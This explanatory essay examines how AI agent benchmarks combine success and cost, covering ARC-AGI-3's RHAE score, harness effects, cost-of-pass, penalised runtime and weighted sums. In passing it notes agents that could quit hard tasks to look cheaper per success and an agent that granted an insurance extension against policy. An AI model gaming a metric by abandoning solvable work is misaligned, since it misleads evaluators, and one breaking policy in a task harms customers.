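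ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) also lists new versions of several public games dated 14 April, the same day as the revision. Anyone comparing public scores before and after that day has to allow for changes in the games as well as the formula.

### Baselines that rest on two people

The foundation describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished every game, which was the condition for including a game. But only 145 of the 342 attempts (42%) in the foundation's table for the 25 public games reached the end. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80.

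These numbers affect the baselines because a level's median includes only the people who completed it. If only two people finish, the less efficient one's action count becomes the baseline. In sp80, one person's action count on the last level is therefore the baseline for 29% of the game score. If that person took many unnecessary actions, the baseline is easier for every agent to match.

The April revision did not help here. When two or three people complete a level, the median rule picks the second-best person, as the old rule did. Two or three people completed the last level in five of the 25 public games. The new rule is more lenient only when four or more people finish, which usually happens on earlier levels, where the weights are smaller.

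The group of players used to set the baseline also shrinks during a game. Nearly everyone completes the first level, so its median reflects ordinary players. Only the stronger players are left by the end, and an agent has to match their median.

A score of 100% is well above what the average tester achieved. For example, four of the ten people who tried the six-level game ft09 finished it, and the others completed three, two, two, one, zero and zero levels. Even if all ten had played with perfect efficiency, the cap based on completed levels would have limited their average score to about 46%.

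### Objections to the score

momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that the foundation took its baseline only from people who succeeded and then set "100% human-solvable" beside "<1% AI solved". The post calls this "basically p-hacking", a term for choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result. The criticism of the comparison is fair, since one number records whether any two people finished a game and the other is an average of squared efficiencies. The foundation did publish its criterion and, for the public games, the recordings that allow others to check it.

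The scores still show a real gap between people and AI at launch. The foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human baseline on a level, so a completed level scores at least (1 ÷ 5)² = 4%, and an agent that completed every level would score at least 4% overall. An agent that scored 0.5% therefore completed at most 0.5 ÷ 4 = 12.5% of the levels, by weight. People finished 42% of their attempts at whole games, although those were the easier public games.

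Another complaint, raised in a Hacker News discussion of *ARC-AGI-3*, is that the score doesn't show how many levels a model completed. This matters most for mid-range scores. A score of 11% could come from an agent that finished every game with three times the human action count, or from one that played 11% of the games perfectly and completed nothing in the rest. Most people would call the first agent slow and the second narrow. The designers argue that a completion rate would reward brute force, but publishing it beside RHAE would avoid the ambiguity without changing the formula.

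Critics in the same discussion also thought it unfair to compare models with the second-best person instead of an average one. The switch to the median partly addresses this objection. Small differences still lower the score a lot, since an agent that takes 12 actions against a baseline of ten gets only 69% for the level. In its prompt, the foundation tells models to win but doesn't mention the number of moves. However, people received the same prompt and earned their bonus for finishing, regardless of speed.

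Another objection is that the score counts only moves in the game, so an agent can think for an hour before each one without losing points. The foundation answers that RHAE measures how much experience of a game a player needs, and that cost should be shown on a separate axis, as on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

This answer is reasonable for a measure of learning, but leaving reasoning uncounted makes comparison with human play harder when an agent can write programs. In one advanced test, GPT-6 Astra could run its own code. For tu93, a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote three programs, to find routes, handle combat and model the patrols. An agent with such tools can test plans in its own copy of the game, and RHAE counts only the moves it makes in the real one. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats the results of that test as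 the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### The limit of five times the human count

The foundation introduced the limit because testing one model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The paper says that stopping agents early may lower their scores but calls the difference negligible, since a level that takes more than five times the baseline would earn less than 4% anyway.

That argument applies only to the level where the agent stops. Levels come in a fixed order, so an agent that runs out of actions on one level also forfeits all the later ones. In a five-level game, an agent that needs six times the baseline on level 2 and exactly the baseline on every other level would score (1 + 2 × 0.028 + 3 + 4 + 5) ÷ 15 = 87% without the limit. With the limit, it completes only level 1 and scores 1 ÷ 15 = 7%.

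How often this happens depends on how agents learn. An agent that hasn't worked out a level after five times the human action count may never do so, in which case the limit doesn't affect its score. But some players start slowly and then improve. In vc33, StochasticGoose made nearly 350 fruitless clicks before it learned which parts of the screen responded and began to use that knowledge. People need fewer than five actions on the first level of that game. If the baseline were five, the limit would stop such an agent after 25 actions, with almost the whole game left to play.

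Human testers also had trouble at the start of some games. In cd82, two of 11 people never got past level 2, but most of those who did went on to finish the game. The foundation took this to mean that the introduction was difficult but the rest of the game was manageable. Testers had a time limit of 20 to 30 minutes but no limit on actions, so someone slow to understand the rules could still reach the last level.

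The paper's argument supports calling the limit's effect on scores "negligible" for agents that play efficiently from the start and for agents that never make progress, but it doesn't establish this for agents in between. Running a few of those agents without the limit would show how many points they lose to it.

### GPT-6 Astra's results

Scores rose quickly after the launch. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July 2026 and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

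In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games at six settings of reasoning effort, each with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter adds two OpenAI features, one that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and one that condenses long records. These features led to Sol's threefold gain in July.

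| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

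The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness. It also worked faster with the Provider Adapter and used 49% fewer tokens on games, including public ones, that both harnesses solved at the same effort setting.

With both harnesses, the maximum reasoning setting also cost the least, and the setting without reasoning cost the most. This is probably because an agent that reasons before it moves needs fewer moves, and it has to reread the record for every move. On the Standard harness, the low setting scored half as much as no reasoning, which doesn't fit the pattern and may be partly chance.

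Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. The 99.9% is also the highest of six results on the Provider Adapter, but the other five are so close that choosing the best one hardly matters.

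At launch earlier in the year, the foundation planned an official leaderboard without special harnesses, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence and not the ingenuity of the people who built software around it. In July, OpenAI complained that the official setup discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. The foundation replied that a standard setup without company-specific features kept the comparison fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported. Since Astra, the foundation has published and labelled both kinds of result, on the grounds that they serve different purposes. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it.

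### Efficiency as all or nothing

At maximum effort on the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its score does not show this margin. Because of the caps, an agent that exactly matched the baseline on every level would score 100%, and so would one that used half as many actions. RHAE can therefore show that an agent has reached the human baseline, but readers need the action counts to see how far it has gone beyond it.

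The foundation found a "more binary-like pattern" in the leading models than the designers had expected. Once a model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The designers had thought that even an agent able to finish a game would need many more actions than people to explore it, which is true of brute-force agents.

If this holds generally, squaring the ratio matters much less for the leading models than one would expect from the arguments over it. An agent that either matches the human baseline on a level or fails to complete it gets the same score whether or not the ratio is squared, and that score is the weighted share of levels it completed. The efficiency term would then mainly lower the scores of brute-force agents. Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness would mean that it failed to complete roughly a third of the levels by weight. This can't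 be confirmed from the score alone, since an agent that completed every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline would score nearly the same.

Astra needed about half as many actions as the median person but cost about 25 times as much. Running it at the maximum setting on the Provider Adapter cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

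### Results since September

Several models now score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%. Smaller and cheaper models score far lower, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%. Of the 15 ARC-AGI-3 scores listed since the start of September, six are above 96%, seven are about 10% or below, and the other two are 35.00% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 72.44% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

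The list doesn't show which harness produced each score. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports both figures for two of the models, from the results that the foundation released on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8% respectively. The list evidently shows the higher figure for each. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on the Standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, so their order depends on the harness.

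Entrants in the public competition must publish their systems, which run offline. The team from Tufa Labs, the group behind StochasticGoose, won with 72.56%, but nobody has yet claimed the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3. The foundation plans to launch a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027.

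## Cost per success and penalties for failure

SPL, WES and RHAE all need a reference cost, and for most paid work nobody has measured one. Dividing total cost by the number of solved tasks doesn't require one. It gives the dollars spent per solved task, which a reader can compare with a budget or a wage.

### Deriving cost-of-pass

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define cost-of-pass as the expected cost of getting one correct answer from a model. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the user keeps trying until one does. Let N be the expected number of attempts. The user always makes the first attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the user is back at the start, with N more attempts to expect:

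N = 1 + (1 − p) × N

Solving for N gives 1 ÷ p. If an attempt costs C on average, then:

cost-of-pass = C ÷ p

An agent that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds a tenth of the time therefore has a cost-of-pass of $10. Limiting the number of attempts doesn't change this figure. With at most five attempts, the user spends $4.10 on average for a 41% chance of success, and $4.10 ÷ 0.41 is again $10.

Evaluators estimate cost per success by dividing the cost of all runs by the number of successes. Agent A spent $13.00 on four successes, or $3.25 each, and agent B spent $3.50 on two, or $1.75 each. A's successful runs cost only $2.00 each, but the $5.00 it spent failing task 5 adds $1.25 per success. In CarryOn, Li and colleagues count failed runs because an average over successful runs would leave out the resources that failures use.

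B costs $1.75 per success, just over half as much as A, but that figure applies only to tasks B can do. B may never solve the other three tasks, no matter how much is spent on them.

Researchers soon applied cost-of-pass to agents, for example in *Efficient Agents* (2025). *Taming Scylla* (2026) makes it the primary measure for coding agents but writes the formula as total cost divided by pass rate. This formula is correct only if "total cost" means the cost of one attempt. If the numerator were the cost of all five runs, A's figure would be 13 ÷ 0.8 = $16.25, five times the correct value.

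### Prices per success in 2026

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, had 18 models attempt 507 business support tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, 20 times each. Six of the models show how the division works:

| Model | Success rate | Cost of all runs | Cost per success | Tasks solved in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | $800 | $0.127 | 82 |
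| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | $870 | $0.131 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | $1,721 | $0.291 | 231 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | $3,206 | $0.475 | 241 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.2% | $59 | $3.13 | 0 |
| o3-pro | 19.3% | $36,803 | $18.80 | 4 |

Cost per success is useful for identifying models that are cheap to run but rarely succeed. MiniMax-M2.5 was by far the cheapest model to run, but it succeeded in only 19 of 10,140 runs, so each success cost more than six times as much as one from Claude Opus 5.

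Cost per success doesn't show how the successes are spread across tasks. Twenty successes on one task count the same as one success on each of 20 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per success, but it solved only 82 tasks all 20 times, whereas GPT-6 Astra solved 231 all 20 times despite a lower success rate. Li, Ko and colleagues therefore also divide the total cost by the number of tasks solved in all 20 runs. On that measure, Astra moves from eighth place to second, at $7.45, and Sol drops from first to third, at $9.76. These figures depend on how many runs the evaluator chose to make, so they are not what a buyer would pay for a reliable agent.

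The costs are estimates based on token use and the lowest list prices on 20 September 2026. They leave out the simulated customer, the grading and any damage done by failed runs.

### Retries and checks

The derivation assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that a failure doesn't change the chance of success on the next attempt. A benchmark comes close to this by restoring the environment before every run, but real work often can't be reset. In one failed insurance run, an agent gave a customer a third payment extension in one year, though the policy allowed only two, so a second attempt would have started from an account that was already wrong.

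Even with a clean reset, p has to be the probability of success on the specific task. An agent with a 50% success rate may solve half of its tasks every time and the other half never. Its cost per success over the whole set implies that a failed task needs about two more attempts, but no number of attempts would solve it. The agents in CyberGym-E2E mostly failed again on a plain retry, so they were closer to this case than to a series of coin tosses.

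The derivation also assumes that the user can recognise a success at no cost. Erol and colleagues exclude the cost of checking from their main results, although they note that an evaluator could add it to C. Checking can easily cost more than the attempt itself. If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds half the time, cost-of-pass is $2. Paying a person $1 to check each result raises it to $4.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyzes agents that retry until a fallible checker accepts the result. If the checker accepts an attempt with probability s, the user needs 1 ÷ s attempts on average, however many of the accepted results are wrong. Suppose the $1 checker passes every correct result and one in five wrong ones. It then accepts 60% of attempts, so the user stops after 1.67 attempts on average and spends $3.33 instead of $4. The user spends less only because some of the accepted answers are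 wrong. One in six accepted results is now wrong, so the cost per correct result is still $4.

In the extreme case, cost per success can rank random guessing above a capable model. Erol and colleagues had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, pick answers at random on GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Its cost-of-pass, or expected cost per correct answer, was $0.0002. OpenAI's o1 answered 74% of the questions correctly at $0.25 per attempt, for a cost-of-pass of about $0.34. The guesser is right once in four tries on average, but only someone who already knows the answer can tell which try was correct. The paper's suggested remedies include excluding random guessers from the comparison, requiring a consistent answer when the options are shuffled, and adding a charge for failed attempts.

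### Two ways to average

With more than one task, the result depends on whether the evaluator divides before or after averaging. Suppose that two tasks each cost $1 per attempt, and that an agent solves one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Ten attempts at each cost $20 and bring ten successes on average:

total cost ÷ total successes = $20 ÷ 10 = $2.00

The cost-of-pass is 1 ÷ 0.9 = $1.11 for the easy task and 1 ÷ 0.1 = $10.00 for the hard one:

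average of the two ratios = ($1.11 + $10.00) ÷ 2 = $5.56

The ratio of totals, $2.00, is the average cost of a success when the agent attempts every task equally often. Nine out of ten of those successes came from the easy task, so the figure mostly describes that task. It suits a user who can accept whichever tasks succeed, such as a company that sends failures to human staff. The average of ratios, $5.56, is the expected cost per task of retrying until every task is solved. A user who needs both tasks solved should expect to pay $11.11, far more than the $4 implied by the ratio of totals.

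An agent that solved each task with probability 0.5 would have the same ratio of totals, $2.00. Its average of ratios would also be $2.00, and completing both tasks would cost $4 on average.

Li, Ko and colleagues use the ratio of totals, while Erol and colleagues average over problems. Published figures for "cost per success" are therefore not always comparable, even when both count the failed runs. For example, GPT-5.4's ratio of totals is 13 cents, but its average over problems is infinite. The model failed all 20 runs on about 9% of the 507 tasks, so the measured p for those tasks is 0 and their cost-of-pass is infinite.

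### A human expert's price

Erol and colleagues keep the average finite by including a human expert among the options. For each problem, they take the lower of the model's cost-of-pass and the price of hiring an expert, then average over the problems. They assume that the expert is always right and estimate the price from typical pay and working time. By their estimate, an expert costs $58 for a question from GPQA Diamond and $20 for a problem from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition.

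They tested ten models released between May 2024 and January 2025, all long since superseded, on six sets of questions. Each model answered up to 128 questions per set, eight times each. The results for the 30 AIME problems of 2024 include:

| Model | Accuracy | Cost per attempt | Average with a $20 expert | Average with a $4.55 expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.1% | $0.02 | $2.03 | $0.49 |
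| o1 | 72.5% | $0.52 | $2.85 | $1.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | $0.04 | $3.41 | $0.84 |
| o1-mini | 53.3% | $0.07 | $4.80 | $1.19 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | $0.01 | $14.01 | $3.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.5% | $0.0002 | $15.33 | $3.49 |

Most of the money in these averages goes to the expert. Llama-3.1-8B's $15.33 is almost exactly the price of an expert for 23 of the 30 problems, spread over all 30 (23 × $20 ÷ 30). The model's own charges are too small to show. For most of these models, the figure is close to the share of problems that the model never solved in eight runs, multiplied by the expert's price. (Eight runs can easily miss a problem that the model would solve now and then.)

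The expert's price therefore acts as a penalty for failure, and changing it can change the ranking. The last column uses pay rates from India. With the cheaper expert, o1 drops from second place to fourth because it costs far more per attempt than its closest rivals and its extra successes now save less money.

The same method reverses the order of agents A and B, assuming each would get the same result every time it ran a task. If an expert charges $20 for each task an agent can't solve, A averages (4 × $2 + $20) ÷ 5 = $5.60 per task and B averages (2 × $1 + 3 × $20) ÷ 5 = $12.40. B is cheaper only if the expert charges less than $3 per task. This comparison slightly favours A because it assumes the user knows in advance which tasks each agent will fail and sends them straight to the expert. Including the money spent on failed attempts, $5.00 for A and $1.50 for B, raises the break-even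 price to $4.75.

Erol and colleagues also ran a small test with agents, on 16 customer service tasks from the Tau-bench benchmark. They priced a human worker at $2.06 per task, and the average costs for nine models ranged only from $1.22 to $1.89. Even a poor model can't score very badly when human help is cheap.

### Penalised average runtime

A fixed penalty is older than language models. Solvers are programs that search for solutions to hard logical problems, and some problems would keep them busy for years, so researchers stop them at a time limit. Nobody then knows how long the solver would have needed. Penalised average runtime, or PAR, counts every unsolved problem as a multiple of the limit:

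PAR = (time on solved tasks + factor × limit × number of unsolved tasks) ÷ number of tasks

*ParamILS* (2014), first published in 2009, gives this rule as part of a method for tuning solvers and requires the factor to be at least 1. Its developers had also tried minimising the median running time, but the resulting settings timed out on a large share of the problems, since a median does not penalise failures that make up less than half of the total.

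For agents, PAR can count actions instead of time. With a factor of two and a limit of 50 actions, an unsolved task counts as 100 actions. Agent A scores (4 × 20 + 100) ÷ 5 = 36, and agent B scores (2 × 10 + 3 × 100) ÷ 5 = 64. Lower is better, so A now wins. B gains nothing by quitting after five actions, because an unsolved task still counts as 100. PAR therefore removes the reward for giving up early that exists in WES and in cost per success, but it no longer measures the time or actions the agent actually used.

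Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, make the role of the factor clearer by converting PAR into a value between 0 and 1 for each task:

value = 1 − time ÷ (factor × limit), or 0 if unsolved

A solution found just before the time limit is worth half as much as an instant one with a penalty factor of two, and 0.9 times as much with a factor of ten. Researchers who compare solvers often choose ten because speed then hardly matters. According to *Solving Set Optimization Problems by Cardinality Optimization via Weak Constraints* (2016), a factor of ten keeps running time in the score while strongly emphasizing the number of problems solved.

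*Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) reports the same results with three different factors. The paper compares three methods on 240 problems with a limit of 300 seconds:

| Method | Solved | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL | 213 | 54 | 88 | 358 |
| TCT | 175 | 96 | 178 | 828 |
| TOT | 89 | 196 | 385 | 1,895 |

The order stays the same, but the ratio between the worst and best scores grows from 3.6 to 5.3. With a factor of ten, penalties make up 94% of CL's score and over 99% of TOT's. The last column therefore mostly reflects the number of failures, and doesn't show that all three methods averaged between 19 and 24 seconds on the problems they solved.

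The annual SAT Competition, which compares solvers for a central type of logical problem, has used a factor of two and a limit of 5,000 seconds in recent years. Graham and colleagues call these values "essentially arbitrary" and tested how much they mattered in 2023. The winner stayed in first place with every factor they tried, but with the factor at two, the fourth-place solver would have won if the limit had been much below 1,000 seconds. Two other entrants could not have beaten the winner under any rule that prefers faster solutions, because the winner had solved at least as many problems as they had at every point in time.

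Agents A and B follow the same pattern. A wins with any factor of 1 or more. But with a limit below 20 actions, A would solve nothing, and B would win if the limit allowed the ten actions it needs.

PAR also depends on how hard the problems are, so scores from different problem sets aren't comparable. *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021), which studies programs that choose a solver for each problem, rescales PAR so that 0 means choosing the best solver for each problem and 1 means using the single best solver for all of them. An evaluator of agents could use a similar scale, but would first need results from several agents on every task.

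### The inverse efficiency score in psychology

Psychologists have divided cost by success since 1978, when Townsend and Ashby proposed the inverse efficiency score for experiments in which people answer quickly but sometimes wrongly:

inverse efficiency score = average response time ÷ share of correct answers

Someone who averages 652 milliseconds and gets 95% right scores 652 ÷ 0.95 = 686. Most studies average only the times of correct answers, although Liesefeld and Janczyk (2018), in *Combining speed and accuracy to control for speed-accuracy trade-offs(?)*, think the original version also included the times of wrong answers, as cost-of-pass does. A more important difference from cost-of-pass is that people in these experiments answer each question only once. Without retries, there is no reason in the setup to divide time by accuracy rather than combine the two in some other way.

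Bruyer and Brysbaert (2011), in *Combining Speed and Accuracy in Cognitive Psychology*, hoped that the inverse efficiency score would give a clearer picture than speed and accuracy separately. They reanalysed existing studies using the score and found that some effects disappeared, new ones appeared and others did not change. Their largest test used 38,335 French words, each shown to 25 people who had to decide whether it was a real word. How common a word is explained 33% of the variation in response times but only 12% of the variation in the score. No word's average response time exceeded 1,500 milliseconds, but some scores exceeded 15,000 because the formula divides by the proportion of correct answers, which was close to zero for those words.

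The two measures did equally well on words that at least 90% of people got right. Bruyer and Brysbaert therefore advise against using the score below 90% accuracy, and recommend checking speed and errors separately even above it. Success rates on most agent benchmarks are far below that level. Where an agent can retry, dividing cost by a low success rate still gives the correct cost per success, but the estimate is just as unstable.

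The score also misleads when people differ in how much accuracy they give up for speed. Liesefeld and Janczyk simulated people of equal ability, some hasty and some cautious. In one small example from their data, the hasty group averaged 353 milliseconds with 71% correct, and the cautious group averaged 624 milliseconds with 98% correct. Their inverse efficiency scores were 496 and 638, so haste alone made the hasty group look much better. B has a similar advantage over A on cost per success if it habitually quits hard tasks it could solve.

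Psychologists disagree about whether another formula can correct for this. Liesefeld and Janczyk favour the balanced integration score, which puts speed and accuracy on a common scale and subtracts one from the other. In their simulations, it was much less sensitive to haste. Vandierendonck (2021) ran four further sets of simulations in *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures* and concluded that no combined score is reliably immune to haste. The balanced score was immune only when gains in speed and losses in accuracy offset each other exactly. Vandierendonck adds that Townsend and Ashby had warned against using their score where people might be trading accuracy for speed. Liesefeld and Janczyk (2022) reply in *Same same but different* that the balanced score does control for differences in this trade-off between groups of people, which is the closer parallel to comparing agents.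 However, the common scale depends on the averages and spread of everyone in the sample, so adding one agent to a leaderboard would change the scores of all the others.

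## The trade-off inside each formula, and plotting success against cost instead

Any formula that combines success and cost into one score sets how much extra spending cancels out a given gain in success. Designers seldom state this exchange rate, but a reader can work it out by increasing success in the formula and finding the added cost that returns the score to its original value.

### Exchange rates in products

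In SPL, halving the efficiency ratio cancels doubling the success rate, which is why agents A and B tied at 0.40. RHAE squares the ratio. If neither of two agents beats the human baseline and one takes twice as many actions as the other, it earns a quarter as much per level and has to complete four times as many equally weighted levels to catch up. Both scores follow the same pattern:

score = success rate × (efficiency ratio)^k

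Halving the ratio cancels a 2^k-fold rise in success, so a designer who wants success to count for more can lower k. With k = 0.5, A scores 0.8 × 0.71 = 0.57 and B still scores 0.40.

Because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, a slow agent's score is capped. With a squared ratio, an agent that takes twice the reference number of actions scores at most 0.25, even if it succeeds in every run. It therefore loses to an agent that succeeds in only slightly more than a quarter of its runs but uses the reference number of actions in those.

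When a score multiplies success by efficiency, the trade-off between them changes as the success rate rises. At a success rate of 10%, one more percentage point raises the score by a tenth, enough to cancel a 10% increase in path length. At 90%, one more point cancels an increase of only 1.1%. The last few points of success therefore offset the smallest increases in path length, although a user who wants to leave an agent unsupervised may value them most.

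### Weighted sums

In a weighted sum, the exchange rate depends on the weights and also on how the designer scales cost. Khurana and Jain (2025), in *SoK*, propose a score of this kind for security agents that find a flaw in software, exploit it and repair it. It begins with a weighted sum of three parts:

- the share of targets for which the agent produces a patch that passes the tests
- the share of those patches that prove correct on closer checking
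- time efficiency, which is 1 minus the average share of the time budget used

The evaluator chooses the weights and the time budget. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with 0.5 on success and 0.2 on time. An agent that patches ten percentage points more of its targets gains 0.05, but it loses that gain if it also uses another quarter of its time budget. With the same weights, ten points of success therefore offset 15 extra minutes per target if the budget is one hour, and 30 if it is two hours.

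Khurana and Jain then multiply the sum by a second figure, which compares the planning, memory and other abilities the agent used with what the task required. They intend this to deny any credit for an efficient failure, but it only reduces the credit. An agent that abandons every target immediately produces no patches but uses almost none of its time, so it earns nearly the full 0.2 for time efficiency before the multiplication. Abilities have levels from 1 to 5, so even an agent at the lowest level on every ability keeps at least a fifth of that. Multiplying time efficiency by the share of targets patched would remove this credit.

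Agents A and B show how much the scaling can matter. Suppose a score weights success rate and economy equally, where economy is 1 minus the ratio of average actions per task to an action budget. A averages 26 actions and B averages 7.

| Budget | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 actions | 0.575 | 0.613 |
| 50 actions | 0.640 | 0.630 |
| 100 actions | 0.770 | 0.665 |

In this sum, one extra success offsets a number of extra actions equal to the budget multiplied by the weight on success and divided by the weight on economy. With equal weights, that number is the budget itself. A solves two more tasks than B but takes 95 more actions, or 47.5 per extra success, so with equal weights A scores higher whenever the budget is more than 47.5 actions.

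Some designers scale cost by the range among the agents being compared, so that the cheapest gets 1 and the most expensive gets 0. The exchange rate between success and cost then depends on which agents are included. With only A and B, A gets 0 for economy and B gets 1, so B wins by 0.70 to 0.40. If a third agent that costs $43.50 is added, A's economy rises to 0.76 and its score to 0.78, which puts it ahead of B even though neither A nor B has changed.

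### Net value

Net value states the exchange rate openly, in money:

net value = value of one success × number of successes − total cost

If a success is worth V dollars to the user, A's net value is 4V − $13.00 and B's is 2V − $3.50. The two are equal at V = $4.75. A is the better choice above that value, B is better between $1.75 and $4.75, and neither is worth running below $1.75. At $4 per success, A's net value is $3.00 and B's is $4.50. At $10, A's is $27.00 and B's is $16.50.

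Cost per success ranks B ahead of A ($1.75 against $3.25) however much a success is worth, because it averages over all of an agent's successes. But the choice between them depends on what A's extra successes cost. A spends $9.50 more than B to solve two more tasks, or $4.75 each. This equals the break-even price for a human expert who finishes the failed tasks, because each extra success saves one expert fee.

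The weighted sum of success and economy is another form of net value, with V replaced by the budget. *ParetoSaddler* (Qian, Park and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea with the formula quality − λ × cost. If quality is the success rate and cost is in dollars per task, λ is 1 ÷ V, and A and B tie at λ = 0.21.

A fixed trade-off between success and cost can work for choosing which agent to buy but mislead during development. Qian and colleagues study software that improves an agent's harness step by step. A harness may cost little because many of its runs stop early. A repair that lets those runs finish raises both success and cost, so it may be rejected under a strict trade-off even though later repairs could cut the waste. Their method therefore keeps any version that credibly improves either quality or cost without a severe loss on the other, and applies the user's preference only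 at the end. On the benchmark ClawMark, quality rose from 70.9% to 81.4% while cost fell from $1.17 to $1.01 per task. A search guided by quality alone ended 7.5 points lower and cost more.

A difficulty with net value is that V differs from user to user. An evaluator can leave V open and publish the break-even prices, such as the $4.75 here, for readers to compare with their own V.

### When savings may offset failures

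Designers of country rankings have long had to decide whether a high score on one part should make up for a low score on another. OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, contrasts sums with geometric means. A geometric mean of two parts ranks agents in the same order as their product. In a sum, the gain needed on one part to offset a given loss on another is the same at every level. In a geometric mean, a country with a very low score on one part needs a much larger gain elsewhere to offset it, so countries with low scores prefer sums. Sums also favor agents that give up at once. With equal weights, an agent that scores 0 on success and 1 on economy gets 0.5 in a sum and 0 in a product.

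The OECD points out that the weights in both kinds of formula are rates of exchange, although people usually think of them as measures of importance. Equal weights also set a rate. A designer who considers success three times as important as cost may give it three times the weight, but with a 50-action budget this makes one success worth 150 actions, or $15.00. Few designers would choose that figure if asked directly.

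For some pairs of measures, the handbook advises against both adding and multiplying. If a gain in economic performance cannot make up for a loss of social cohesion, the designer needs a method that does not let one offset the other. Similarly, for agents, it makes sense to weigh an ordinary failure against money because it wastes money and time, but no number of cheap successes should hide a harmful action, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. Avoiding harmful actions should be a separate condition that an agent must meet before anyone compares costs.

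The OECD accepts composite scores despite the lack of objective weights, provided that the designer is open about the choices. It recommends recalculating the ranking with other weights, scales and ways of combining the parts, then publishing the range of ranks for each country. Khurana and Jain likewise advise evaluators to vary the settings of their score slightly and check that the ranking holds. In the example above, this check would show that the order of A and B depends on whether the budget is 40 or 50 actions.

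### Dollars, tokens and prices that change

Rankings can also depend on whether efficiency is measured in dollars or tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 was on HAL's Pareto frontier less often when measured in dollars than in tokens because of its price. Opus cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, which was 12 and 7.5 times GPT-5's prices of $1.25 and $10.

Tokens also differ in price. Qian and colleagues use separate prices for new input, output, and input that the provider has stored from an earlier call, which is usually cheaper. HAL did not apply this discount to SWE-Agent, a harness for repairing software, and so overstated the cost of those runs. Kapoor and colleagues chose not to compare running times because they ran tasks on hundreds of machines at once, and the delays would not have reflected normal use.

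Prices can change after publication. If the provider of A's model cut its price by 80%, as OpenAI did with o3, A's bill would fall from $13.00 to $2.60. A would then be both cheaper and more successful than B, so it would be the better choice at any value of V. Kapoor and colleagues recommended in 2024 that evaluators publish input and output token counts beside dollar costs, so that anyone can recalculate the results at current prices. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* charts the cost per task of reaching set levels of capability over time.

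Stand-ins for price can mislead buyers. One example in the 2024 paper is a chart from the AI company Mistral that used active parameters (the parameters a model uses to process each token) in place of cost. Mixtral 8x7B looked about as cheap as Llama 2 13B on that chart, but one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral as for Llama.

Real prices can also mislead if the test differs from normal use. The NovelQA benchmark presents all its questions about a novel together, so a model that reads the whole book has to read it only once. In that test, a system that looks up relevant passages cost half as much as a model that reads the whole book. When Kapoor and colleagues asked the questions one at a time, as a reader would, the lookup system cost less than a twentieth as much, with roughly equal accuracy.

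### The Pareto frontier

A chart of success against cost does not require an exchange rate between the two. If one agent solves more tasks than another for less money, every buyer should prefer it, however much a success is worth to them, so the other agent is not on the Pareto frontier.

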